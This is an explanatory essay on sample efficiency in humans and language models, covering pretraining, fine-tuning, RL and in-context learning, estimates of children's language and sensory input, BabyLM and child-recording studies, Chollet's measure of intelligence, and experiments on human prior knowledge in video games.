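# How efficiently humans and AI systems learn, and what models learn from experience

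## Sample efficiency and the ways models learn

A person becomes fluent in a language after encountering at most a few hundred million words. AI companies train a frontier language model, which produces text by predicting what comes next, on tens of trillions of tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and averages about three quarters of an English word. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the difference at nearly a million-fold. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) cites lower figures for both people and models, but the difference is still at least ten thousand-fold.

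Few people dispute this gap in the raw numbers, but they draw opposite conclusions from it. Some infer that the brain learns by a far better method than any used in AI. Others think the comparison is unfair, because a newborn's brain is not blank and a child takes in a great deal besides words. The dispute is about sample efficiency, which is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Applying this idea to a language model takes some care, because the model can learn in four quite different ways.

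### Four ways a model learns

A language model is a network of adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Large models have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Software splits the incoming text into tokens, and the network does a long series of multiplications and additions with them to compute a probability for every token that could follow. Everything a model retains from its training is stored in its parameters.

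**Pretraining** is the first and by far the largest stage. The parameters start out as random numbers. Developers then run a huge body of text through the network, and a procedure called gradient descent adjusts every parameter slightly to make the token that actually came next at each position more probable. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) tracked this process in Pythia, a family of small research models, by measuring perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. For a version with 160 million parameters, perplexity fell from about 63,000 at the first step to about 50 at the last. The changes to the parameters last, and every later stage starts from them. The texts themselves do not stay in the model, except to the extent that the parameters happen to encode them.

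**Fine-tuning** nudges the parameters in the same way, but with a smaller and more specific set of examples. A company might train a pretrained model further on a few thousand well-drafted contracts. *Deeper Insights Without Updates* (2024) describes the goal as adjusting the parameters to reduce the model's errors on one particular task. This produces a new version of the model, and the change is again lasting.

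**Reinforcement learning** (RL) trains a model on its own attempts, so it needs no example text to copy. Developers supply tasks and a way to score answers, the model produces many complete attempts (rollouts), and training makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Patel describes this as manufacturing data, because a developer uses computation to find good attempts, then trains the model to predict them much as it was earlier trained to predict internet text. If the model never succeeds at a task, there is no good attempt to reinforce, which is one reason companies also pay human experts to write worked solutions. Training changes the tendencies encoded in the model's parameters, but the model keeps no record of the individual attempts.

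Fine-tuning and RL make up most of what developers call post-training. Capability improvements increasingly come from this stage, according to *AI Safety Report 2026*, heise online's news account of the International AI Safety Report.

**In-context learning** happens while someone is using the model, and it leaves the parameters alone. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made the effect famous with GPT-3, an early large model. They put worked examples of a task into the model's input, typically between 10 and 100 of them, followed by a new case to solve. Accuracy rose with the number of examples, and it rose more steeply in larger models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024) writes the process down compactly. Given example questions and answers $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_k, y_k)$ and a new question $x_{k+1}$, the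 model draws its answer from

$$\text{LM}(\,\cdot \mid x_1, y_1, \ldots, x_k, y_k, x_{k+1})$$

The model, LM, stays the same, and only the material to the right of the bar changes. The adaptation ends when the conversation does, and the next user gets the same model the last one got. Someone can save the examples and paste them into a new conversation, but the model has to adapt to them again.

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes in-context learning as learning during use, and says it can also be seen as an efficient way to activate knowledge from pretraining. These descriptions are compatible, since a person who learns a new card game in ten minutes also draws on a lot of prior knowledge.

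### Data needed to reach what?

A figure for sample efficiency means little without the level of performance it refers to. Scores on BLiMP, a widely used grammar test, illustrate this. Each item is a pair of slightly different sentences, one grammatical and one not, and a model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so blind guessing scores about 0.5. The Pythia model with 160 million parameters improved from 0.484 to 0.744 over about 300 billion tokens, and a larger Pythia model reached 0.805. The pooled human score is 0.96, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026), which reviewed language models as stand-ins for infants learning syntax.

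We can say how much data the smaller Pythia model needed to reach a threshold of 0.7, but not how much it would need to reach human accuracy, because it never did. *Reading Without a Reader* estimates the model's data at roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times a child's, but calls the comparison illustrative only. Even that ratio compares a child who reached one level with a model that stopped at a lower one.

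Whether models trained on child-sized amounts of text look like fast learners also depends on the standard. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* concludes that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level on any syntax test. Yet much of their learning takes place within the first 10 million words. They look quick if the standard is learning most of the grammar they will ever learn, but slow or unsuccessful if it is adult competence.

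### Lifetime data, extra data and compute

Fixing the bar still leaves open what to count. Arguments about the gap tend to slide between three quantities:

- *Lifetime data* is everything a learner has taken in, from birth or from the start of pretraining, up to the point where it reaches the bar.
- *Extra data* is what a learner needs for one new task, given everything that came before.
- *Compute per example* is the number of arithmetic operations the learner spends on each piece of data, usually counted in FLOP (floating-point operations).

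The main comparison of words with tokens concerns lifetime data. A developer who fine-tunes a pretrained model on a thousand examples and reports that it learned from a thousand examples is counting only the extra data. Wellesley College's *AI Learning Efficiency* makes this point about language: an approach that doesn't use billions of tokens must either use some other technique or start from a pretrained model, which was itself trained on billions of tokens.

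The amount of data a learner needs can also fall as it learns. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the growth of children's vocabularies and found that children get better at turning what they hear into new words. Language models showed no such acceleration, even when trained on speech addressed to children. An average over childhood therefore doesn't show that children need less speech to learn each new word as they get older, and comparing models with two-year-olds would give a different result from comparing them with six-year-olds.

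Gwern and Patel seem to disagree about whether a pretrained model can learn a new task from little extra data. In the essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), Gwern is puzzled that neural networks need such vast pretraining when they appear roughly as good as people at learning from small data in narrow like-for-like comparisons. His examples include in-context learning. Patel, discussing professional skills, says that an educated person does not need a hundred professors to pick up a new programming language, whereas a pretrained model needs examples and grading from at least hundreds of experts for each skill.

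Much of the conflict arises because the two observations concern different ways of learning and different standards of performance. A model needs little extra data to pick up a pattern from a few examples in its input, but developers need a lot to teach it dependable professional work through fine-tuning and RL. Neither observation refutes the other, though Patel's is harder to explain by a person's head start, since the model in his comparison has had one too.

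*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how researchers once took the poor performance of machine-learning systems on few-example tasks as evidence that people learn differently, by quickly building models from prior knowledge. Systems trained only on next-token prediction later turned out to be good at such tasks, which weakened that argument. But their success settled less than it seemed to, because they had needed an enormous amount of data over the whole of their training.

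People comparing sample efficiency most often leave out compute per example. A student might work through a textbook problem once or twice, while in RL, Patel notes, the model may produce hundreds or thousands of attempts at every task. The two have had the same amount of data if we count tasks, but the model has had far more if we count attempts. Which count is right depends partly on what we treat as data, since each attempt adds a new score but no new human-made problem.

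Which data we count can change who looks more efficient, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben both learn a new card game until they can win half their games against the same opponent. Ana has already played 2,000 games of something similar, while Ben has never played cards. Ana reaches the target in 20 games and Ben in 60. Measured by extra data, Ana is three times as efficient. Measured by lifetime data, which includes all earlier card games, Ben is far more efficient, because he needed 60 games and she needed 2,020. Suppose also that Ana spent half an hour thinking about each new game afterwards and Ben spent five minutes, for a total of ten hours for her and five for him. Some of her lead in extra data may have come from the additional thinking, and Ben might have needed fewer games if he had spent as long on each one.

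### Intelligence relative to priors and experience

The card game leaves one thing unsaid, namely how much Ana's old game actually helps with the new one. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), built a definition of intelligence around that kind of question. Chollet, then a researcher at Google, objected to the habit of judging AI systems by their skill at a task, since a developer can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough training data. He proposed to define intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, relative to the learner's prior knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalizing. Schematically, each task contributes

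$$\frac{\text{skill} \times \text{generalization difficulty}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

and the learner's intelligence is a weighted average of this over the tasks.

Chollet gives the terms an exact meaning through the length of computer programs. Let $S$ be the shortest program that plays the card game well enough, and $H(S)$ its length. Let $H(S \mid L_0)$ be the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when it can use the learner's starting state, $L_0$, for free. The learner's priors are then the share of the solution that it already has:

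$$P = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid L_0)}{H(S)}$$

If $S$ is 1,000 bits long and Ana needs only 400 more bits given what she knows, her priors are 0.6. If Ben needs 900 more bits, his priors are 0.1. Experience is the amount by which each new piece of data could shorten what is still missing, summed over all the practice and divided by $H(S)$. Irrelevant material and repetition of what the learner has already absorbed add nothing to it. Generalization difficulty is the share of $S$ that is still missing given the starting state and the simplest program that would have handled every practice game perfectly. It is high when later games require something that the practice games did not.

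The definition needs both priors and experience because leaving out either one would overrate some systems. If a programmer writes a winning strategy directly into a machine, the machine needs no practice, so a measure that counted only experience would rate it as infinitely efficient. Counting priors makes its score very low, because the denominator is no longer near zero and the generalization difficulty is close to zero, since the machine has nothing left to work out. A system that starts with little and practises for a billion games would be overrated by a measure that counted only priors and final skill.

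For a language model, whether pretraining counts as experience or prior knowledge depends on the question. The trillions of pretraining tokens are experience if the question is how the model acquired language, but whatever they left in the parameters is prior knowledge if the question is how fast it learns a new card game. Chollet also counts only relevant, novel information as experience, so the ratio of a model's raw tokens to a person's words is not a ratio of experience in his sense and may be a poor guide to it.

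No general method exists for computing $H$, so the formula is mostly useful as a guide to making careful comparisons. Chollet advises comparing learners only when they have similar priors, listing those priors, and fixing a level of skill that all of them can reach before counting how much experience each one needs. He treats computation, time and energy as separate kinds of efficiency that one could add. He says his is not the one true definition of intelligence, and the commentary *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion reduces to it, though it accepts that acquiring skills quickly is one manifestation of intelligence. This dispute hardly matters for sample efficiency, because the advice about comparisons holds whatever one calls the result. In the usual comparisons between people and language models, the two do not have similar priors.

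### Two readings of the gap

The better-algorithm reading is that people learn more from each example because the brain uses a learning method that AI developers have not found. Patel holds this view, as does Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who takes the human cortex as proof that such a method exists. Albert Gu puts it more loosely in *More learning, less data*, saying that human learning shows that some algorithm, training objective, architecture or combination of them can do better than current models.

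On one view, most of the gap in sample efficiency between people and AI systems comes from an unequal comparison. People bring evolved brains and years of varied experience to a task, while the networks they are compared with start from random weights or learn from text alone.

Both readings could be partly right. *Baby Scale* (2026), which trained models on the language that individual children hear, names architecture, the nature of the training and the nature of the data as likely joint causes. But the two readings predict different results if both learners have comparable prior knowledge and input, with no limit on the model's size or compute. The gap should mostly close on the unequal-comparison reading, while a large part of it should remain on the better-algorithm reading.

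## How much data people and models take in

To test either interpretation of the gap, researchers have to give a child and a model comparable input, so they first need to know what each takes in. Words are the easiest input to count, but published ratios of a model's data to a person's still range from about 10,000:1 to 1,000,000:1.

### Counting words

Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes that a person hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has about 105,000 waking hours by age 18, and so takes in about 210 million words. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens. The token count would be closer to 280 million, but the difference hardly matters here. A common figure for a 13-year-old is 100 million words, or about 1,300 per waking hour. Houghton, Zhou and Pluth (2026), in *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and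 Audio-based Language Models*, cite 350 million words for a person of college age.

The amount of language children hear varies widely between homes. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (2023), Frank, a Stanford psychologist who studies how children learn language, estimated that children hear between 100,000 and a million words a month. By that estimate, a five-year-old may have heard between 6 million and 60 million words. Frank added about 10 million words a year for someone who reads two or three books a week, which raises his upper bound for a literate 20-year-old to 400 million.

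Recordings of young children now support these bounds. *The First 1,000 Days (1kD) Project* (Raviv, Hasenfratz and colleagues, 2026) recorded 17 infants in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day, over a median of 944 days. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) reports automatic transcripts of 6 to 27 million words for each of eight of these infants, or roughly 190,000 to 850,000 words a month over their median of 960 days.

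On the other side, OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about half a trillion tokens in 2020. Meta used 15 trillion for Llama 3.1 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout, and Alibaba used 36 trillion for Qwen 3. Here are some of the ratios these figures allow, with tokens converted to words at three quarters of a word each:

| Person | Words so far | Model | Tokens in training | Ratio of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
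| Literate 20-year-old, upper bound | 400 million | GPT-3 | 0.5 trillion | 900 |
| 13-year-old | 100 million | Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion | 110,000 |
| Adult | 200 million | Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 150,000 |
| Five-year-old, lower bound | 6 million | Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion | 5 million |

Most of the disagreement between published ratios comes from these choices. *Baby Scale* compares 10 to 100 million words for a child with 1 to 10 trillion for a model, which gives ratios from 10,000 to 1 million. Patel gets close to 1 million by allowing for corpora of hundreds of trillions of tokens. Sometimes the arithmetic is imprecise. The Transmitter's *The BabyLM Challenge* puts a corpus of a trillion words at 1,000 times the experience of an average 13-year-old, but if the 13-year-old has taken in 100 million words, the ratio is 10,000.

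The ratio has also grown because developers had more text and kept finding it worthwhile to use, not because models became worse at learning. The training corpus grew 80-fold between GPT-3 and Llama 4 Scout. The size of a frontier corpus therefore reflects how much data a developer chose to use, which may be far more than a model needs for any one ability that a child has. Still, the ratio is far from one for every pairing of person and model in the table. Frank's point about the lower bound is hard to dismiss: a child who has heard very little language can still learn the rules of a new board game at school.

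### Counting the senses

Houghton and colleagues warn that comparing a person's words with a model's tokens can mislead, because people meet language in a rich context while a text model gets only the text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, tried to put a number on that context in 2024. He took 2 million optic nerve fibres, 10 bytes per second in each, and 16,000 waking hours (about 58 million seconds) in the first four years:

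$$2\times10^{6} \times 10 \times 5.8\times10^{7} \approx 1.15\times10^{15}\ \text{bytes}$$

For text, he assumed 10 trillion tokens at 2 bytes each, or $2\times10^{13}$ bytes. By these numbers, a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data as a language model. Extending the same assumptions to age 12 gives about 170 times as much.

Several of the inputs are too generous to the child. Koch and colleagues, who recorded from guinea-pig retinas in 2006, estimated that a human retina sends about 10 million bits per second through a million fibres. That is 10 bits per fibre, where LeCun had 80. The two eyes also look at nearly the same scene, so the second adds perhaps 20% to the information and doesn't double it. With about 200 million waking seconds by the age of 12, the total becomes

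$$10^{6} \times 10 \times 1.2 \times 2\times10^{8} = 2.4\times10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

or about 300 terabytes. The text side has grown in the meantime. English carries roughly one bit of information per character and a token is about four characters long, so 40 trillion tokens hold about $1.6\times10^{14}$ bits. The child's retinas are still ahead, by a factor of about 15. If we count the text by the 16 bits it takes to store each token, the factor is only about 4.

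This estimate could easily be several times too high or too low. It relies on data from guinea pigs, and the 20% for the second eye is a judgement. It also makes no allowance for repetition over months and years. A child sees the same kitchen on thousands of mornings, and most of those mornings add very little experience as Chollet defines it, because he counts only novel information. A comparison that counts what a child sees should also count the images and video that many current models train on.

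Patel also accounts for the senses but estimates a very different total, somewhere in the tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. That would be hundreds of times less than a frontier corpus. The two estimates differ mainly in how much visual detail they count. A hundred billion tokens over 18 years of waking life is about 260 tokens per second, while the retinal estimate uses 12 million bits per second. The retinal estimate is more appropriate if the brain learns from fine visual detail, but something closer to Patel's is better if the brain quickly discards nearly everything except objects and events.

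Patel's stronger objection, which doesn't depend on the conversion, is that blind people and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, though they may lack abilities tied to the missing sense. If the volume of visual data explained why people learn from so few words, people born blind would need far more words, and they don't. According to Patel, deaf people who sign and read also take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. The sensory explanation is even harder to defend for people who are both blind and deaf, since they lack both of the senses that models most often imitate.

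One reply is that a deafblind child still takes in a great deal by touching and moving things, feeling what happens as a result, and being around people who respond. How much data this amounts to is uncertain. Rough guesses of the non-visual share of all sensory input range from under 1% to about half. If the higher guess is right, a blind child could still take in more data than a frontier text corpus contains. If the lower one is right, the volume of sensory data explains very little, and whatever the senses contribute must come from something else, such as being able to act and notice the result. I think the objection refutes LeCun's calculation as an explanation of human intelligence, but it doesn't show that physical and social experience is unimportant.

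### Training on a child's share of words

Researchers can also make the comparison closer by giving a model only as many words as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023, has one track with 100 million words and another with 10 million. The texts include transcribed speech to children, film subtitles, out-of-copyright books (some of them for children), simplified Wikipedia articles and recorded conversations. Contestants may otherwise train as they like, and many train on the same text repeatedly. In *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil (2026) made ten passes over the text with their 10-million-word models, which therefore processed about 100 million words.

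Several attractive ideas have done badly. The most popular, training models on short, simple sentences before harder ones as schools do, generally did not produce better models, according to The Transmitter. One exception in 2024 came from Suchir Salhan and collaborators at Cambridge, who trained a model to fill in hidden words. They kept the order of the sentences the same but hid nouns and verbs first, adding determiners, conjunctions and adjectives later. This helped in several languages. Recombining sentences to make extra training text was among the winning approaches in 2023 but had less success the next year.

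GPT-BERT won both tracks in 2024 by combining two training tasks. It learned to predict the next word, as GPT models do, and to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides, as an older model called BERT does. A model can thus train on the same text in more than one way.

Brasoveanu and colleagues, who entered in 2026, changed the network itself. In a standard language model, a mechanism called attention selects relevant earlier words and passes on information about them. Their network adds a second kind of attention that passes on how two words are related, with an abstract label in place of the earlier word's content. The design was partly inspired by infants, who at seven months can learn a pattern such as ABA from a few examples and recognize it in new syllables. Across 140 training and evaluation runs on 10 million words, changing the architecture mattered most for grammar, and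 changing the training task had a smaller effect. Giving the new kind of attention a larger share of the network did not improve results further. Their best 100-million-word model ranked sixth of 55 entries when they wrote the paper.

These results give some support to the better-algorithm reading, since changing the learning method improved performance while the data stayed fixed. But so far the improvements are only over other small models. The review of syntax tests in the previous section found that models trained on 100 million words or fewer do not consistently reach human level.

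Models develop some habits that resemble people's. Houghton and colleagues trained three models on 150 million tokens and looked at how they represent *up* in phrases such as *pick up*. The more common the phrase, the less the model's representation of *up* resembled that of the ordinary preposition, as though the model had stored the phrase as a unit. Experiments on how quickly people recognize *up* suggest that people do something similar. The effect of frequency appeared in all three models, but the effect of how predictable *up* was after the verb varied with model size and the test used.

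### Training on what particular children heard

BabyLM's mixture contains many things no toddler hears. *Baby Scale* instead used transcripts of recordings from head-mounted cameras worn by children aged 6 to 36 months in 20 English-speaking families. The researchers trained one model on each family's transcripts, others on mixtures, and one on all the transcripts, and ran each experiment from five random starting points. They removed any test question containing a word that never occurred in the transcripts.

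A small GPT-2 model's grammar improved clearly with more training data. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, it averaged 55.2% when trained on one family's transcripts and 67.1% when trained on all the families' transcripts. Even with all the data, its estimates of which words are similar in meaning correlated only weakly with people's (0.154). It scored 50.5% on a test of whether a made-up kind of thing inherits the properties of its category and 50.1% on a test of everyday world knowledge, about what guessing would score.

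The low scores come from models trained on very little speech. All 20 families together supplied 2.8 million tokens, or about 2.1 million words, which a child might hear in a little over two months in a talkative home or 21 months in a quiet one. The average family supplied only 142,000 tokens. So the study doesn't show that three years of home speech would teach a model nothing about the world, but it does suggest that grammar is easier than world knowledge to learn from a small amount of transcribed speech. Models trained on similar amounts of data from different families also scored several points apart, so the number of words alone doesn't determine how much a model will learn.

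Children tended to learn words sooner if those words were easier for the models to predict. But a simple count of how often each word occurs explained the ages at which children learned words at least as well as any of the models' predictions did, which makes the resemblance between models and children much less impressive.

### Do learners speed up?

Frank's August 2026 preprint, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, examines how children's rate of learning changes. It uses checklists on which parents marked the words their child could say. The data cover 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Each child had at least three checklists, completed at different times.

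Frank starts from a picture in which every word is a bucket and each time the child hears the word a drop falls in. The child knows the word when the bucket is full. His version lets the drops grow as the child gets older. The probability that a child says a word of difficulty $\delta$ at age $t$ is

$$P = \frac{e^{\theta(t)-\delta}}{1+e^{\theta(t)-\delta}}, \qquad \theta(t) = \xi + \kappa\log\frac{t}{a_0} + \log H$$

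Here $\xi$ is the child's basic efficiency, $a_0$ is a reference age and $H$ is a constant for waking hours. The odds of saying a word rise in proportion to $t^{\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is 1, the drops stay the same size, and the odds rise by 10% between 20 and 22 months. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ for the five datasets range from 10.6 to 13.3. Even at 10.6, the odds nearly triple over the same two months.

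A toddler may hear *book* thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may repeat *ibex* after hearing it a few times. In the fitted model too, words that children learn later need far fewer exposures than earlier words in the same class.

For comparison, Frank trained GPT-2 models on 24 million words of speech to children, about what a three-year-old has heard. He tracked how well they predicted individual words, and the equivalent of $\kappa$ clustered around 1. Repeated passes over the same text could have hidden an acceleration, so he also trained separate models on amounts from half a million to 24 million words. They showed no acceleration either. Each doubling of the data removed about the same share of the remaining reducible error.

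The contrast is large, but children and models are measured somewhat differently. A model only has to predict a word, while a toddler has to pronounce it and a parent has to notice. Some of the children's acceleration may therefore come from getting better at talking. Frank also points out that his evidence comes from how well statistical models fit, and that he didn't manipulate any possible cause of the acceleration.

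The Princeton recordings provide an apparent counterexample. In a March 2026 preprint, Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues trained a separate model on the speech around each of eight children, in the order the child heard it. The models started with random weights and no list of words or speech sounds. One part of the network learned to divide speech into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. When a sequence became reliably predictable, the system added it to a dictionary. At the end of each simulated day, the model went over a sample of speech from earlier days, an idea the researchers took from how sleep seems to support memory.

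The models learned thousands of words, and their vocabularies grew along curves close to those of the corresponding children. These children had learned half the words on a standard checklist by ages ranging from 12 to 22 months. If a model can follow a child's curve, perhaps Frank's flat result reflects ordinary training rather than neural networks in general. But the Princeton team accounted for differences between the children by adjusting the amount of daily review, the number of updates per hour and the learning rate. Because the team adjusted these three settings and modeled only eight children, the close match is weaker evidence than a match predicted in advance.

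The models also had an easier and narrower task than the children. The team replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech generated from the transcripts, so the models did not have to cope with background noise. They learned sequences of sounds, not meanings. A model with *ball* in its dictionary can recognize the sound pattern without knowing what a ball is, so its vocabulary isn't equivalent to a child's.

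### Candidate explanations

In 2023 Frank suggested that children may learn efficiently because evolution has prepared their minds, because their senses help them, or because they learn much of their language in conversation. Any or all of these explanations might be true. The child-data experiments cannot rule out the evolutionary one, though the Princeton models show that a network can find word-like units in speech without any built-in knowledge of a language.

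The best evidence for Frank's suggestion about the senses concerns the meanings of words. MIT Technology Review's *This baby with a head camera helped teach an AI* (2024) describes a New York University model trained on 61 hours of video from one Australian boy, Sam, about 1% of his waking hours over a year and a half. The researchers paired 600,000 frames with 37,500 utterances by the people around him. Training made the model's representations of words and images more similar if they occurred at the same time and less similar if they did not. Although people often talked about things Sam wasn't looking at, the model learned to match words with the right objects. A little visual experience can therefore teach a model something that text alone doesn't.

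Using this sensory data to improve language learning has been harder. When BabyLM added a track with paired images and text in 2024, no team beat the organizers' baseline models. A later test, the EgoBabyVLM Challenge, used about 1,000 hours of unedited video from children's head cameras. *En gelişmiş yapay zekâlar bile öğrenmede bir bebeğin gerisinde kalıyor*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, states that models that do well on tidy datasets fall far short on this footage. More sensory data does not help much if the learning method can't use it, so these failures fit the explanation that people have a better learning algorithm at least as well as they fit the idea that models lack experience.

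The social explanation may be that adults give children especially useful sentences, or that children learn more because they take part in conversation. The evidence for the first idea is weak. Frank notes in his 2026 preprint that parents do not typically adjust their language closely to a child's level. In *Baby Scale*, models generally improved faster on artificial parent-child dialogues written by GPT-4 than on transcripts of real families, perhaps because the artificial ones covered more varied subjects. These experiments hardly test the second idea, since a model trained on a transcript can't point at something and ask what it is. Frank suggested that training chatbots on people's feedback might supply some of what conversation gives a child.

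He also warned that some of the gap may come from the tests. Researchers usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, and give models complex problems in text. This could make models look like worse learners than they are, but it can't explain the whole gap, because human adults pass most of the models' tests after taking in far less language.

The acceleration in children's word learning suggests another explanation, and Frank gives two possible reasons for the acceleration. Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, so an older child can get more from the same sentence. Children also use the words and grammar they already know to work out new ones. If maturation explains most of the acceleration, a model with a fixed network lacks something that develops in a child. If learning to learn explains most of it, ordinary next-word training fails to develop that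 skill from 24 million words of child-directed speech, though a model that could also see what the child sees and respond might still develop it. The Princeton recordings include the video needed to test part of this, but the language models trained on them so far have used only the speech.

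## What a learner already knows before a new task

A preschooler who repeats *ibex* after hearing it a few times already knows what an animal is and how nouns work, so there is little left to learn. On the unequal-comparison reading, adults have the same advantage over AI systems at nearly everything: they learn new things quickly mainly because they know so much already. An essay on the forum LessWrong, which Byrnes answered in the comments, makes the case at length. Its argument has roughly three premises:

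1. How few examples a learner needs depends largely on what it brings to the task.
2. People bring a great deal to almost every task, from evolution and from years of seeing, moving, talking and dealing with other people.
3. The comparisons that make AI systems look worst use networks that start from random weights, which have to learn what a person already knows as well as the task itself.

If these are true, AI systems would do much worse than people in such comparisons even if both learned in exactly the same way.

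Starting knowledge reduces the number of observations a learner needs. Suppose a learner is choosing among $N$ equally plausible rules, and each yes-or-no observation eliminates half of them. Finding the right rule takes $\log_2 N$ observations. A learner who can narrow the possibilities to 1,000 in advance needs 10, while one who starts with a trillion needs 40. The difference is usually larger in practice, because most observations eliminate far fewer than half the rules, and a learner who doesn't know what matters can't seek out the more informative observations.

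A person can become competitive at the video game StarCraft II in under a year of play. By the essay's estimate, DeepMind's AlphaStar imitated about 18 years of recorded human games and then played against versions of itself for 13,300 years. A new human player has already seen maps and knows that armies fight and walls block movement, while AlphaStar had only StarCraft to learn from. The comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from this prior knowledge. Measuring that requires changing what the learners know before they start.

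### Taking away what people know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, made a game look less and less familiar. Every version kept the same layout and shortest route. The player had to pick up a key and reach a door, using platforms and ladders and avoiding spikes and an enemy. The researchers told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. They recruited a different group of 120 people for each version.

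| Change to the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need an unusual sequence of key presses | 3.6 | 6 |
| Plain colored blocks replace recognizable objects | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textures resemble platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of the enemy | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same textures, and no two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
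| Plain blocks for objects, hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these visual cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

Turning the screen so that things fell sideways, or reversing the arrow keys, raised the time to about 3 minutes.

Players used what they already knew to choose their routes. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. With plain blocks, only 42 of the 120 players did, because nothing on the screen suggested that one block would open another. When the researchers hid all the visual cues, players moved almost at random. Many gave up, others said they could finish only by memorizing the game, and the researchers had to raise the pay to keep people playing. The 20-minute average probably leaves out those who quit, so it may understate the difficulty.

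Dubey and colleagues conclude that very general knowledge, such as that distinct objects are worth investigating and that similar-looking things behave alike, matters more than knowing what keys and spikes do. They point out that babies acquire the general kind first. Two-month-old infants expect objects to move as connected wholes, but don't recognize individual objects quickly until they are 18 to 24 months old. The ranking is less certain than it looks in the table, though, because the slowest versions of the game added new changes on top of earlier ones. Plain blocks added 2.5 minutes, and adding decoys to that version added another 3.4.

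The full game was too hard for the RL agents of the time, so the researchers tested an agent on a smaller one. People finished the small game in just under a minute, with about 3,000 key presses. Another group, playing with the visual cues obscured, took 2 minutes and 6,500 presses. The agent needed about 4 million actions in either case. In other versions, hiding the identity of objects, their distinctness or the usable surfaces did not significantly affect its performance. It slowed down only when similar things no longer looked alike, and then it needed nearly twice as many actions. The researchers think this is because the agent used a convolutional network, which checks every part of an image for the same patterns and so has a built-in assumption about similarity.

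Obscuring the small game therefore cut people's advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold. Even in the hardest version of the full game, people took 20 minutes, or about 60,000 presses at 3,000 a minute, which is far fewer than the agent needed for an easier game. The remaining advantage could reflect a better learning method, or it could reflect knowledge that the experiment left intact, since the players still knew how to see and use a keyboard, that things fall, and that games have goals. The researchers also built a version that hid the visual cues, reversed gravity and scrambled the keys. They struggled to finish it, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

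Prior knowledge can also make people learn less. In another small game, with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space, 30 people went straight to the princess, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### Giving a program what people know

In *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) gave a program called EMPA some of the knowledge that people start with. EMPA plays simple two-dimensional games. It gets a list of the objects on the screen and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to see. It also starts with a small language for describing what kinds of objects a game has, how each kind moves, what happens when two kinds touch (from a menu of 14 effects, such as destroying or teleporting), and what wins or loses the game.

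EMPA learns by working out which description fits what has happened so far. If $\theta$ is a description, $s$ the sequence of game states and $a$ the program's own actions, then

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

EMPA starts with all descriptions equally probable, so its prior knowledge lies in what the language can and can't express. Descriptions that predict the observed events well then become more probable. With ten kinds of objects there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible descriptions, but identifying one takes only about $\log_2(3.6 \times 10^{37}) \approx 125$ bits of information, so a few hundred informative moves can be enough to find the right one.

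To gather information, EMPA brings together kinds of objects that it has not yet seen touch. It then uses the most probable description of the game as a simulator to search for a winning sequence of actions.

The researchers compared it with 300 people on 90 games, with 20 people playing each. All objects appeared as colored blocks. They scored efficiency as

$$\frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels won}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

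so a player who won all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps would score 0.005. EMPA was within a factor of ten of people on 79 of the 90 games, and beat them on roughly two-thirds. A standard deep RL agent called DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In one game the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key. EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps, about as fast as the median person, while DDQN took 250,000 to finish two and never finished the rest.

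This shows that suitable starting knowledge can make learning more efficient by a factor of a thousand or more. But EMPA's starting knowledge suited these games unusually well. The games are written in a fuller version of the same language, so the right answer was nearly always among the possibilities EMPA considered. People's knowledge helps them in these games and also in everyday situations such as cooking, arguing and dealing with traffic. Tsividis and colleagues say it is an open question whether their approach would work as well on tasks that match its starting knowledge less closely.

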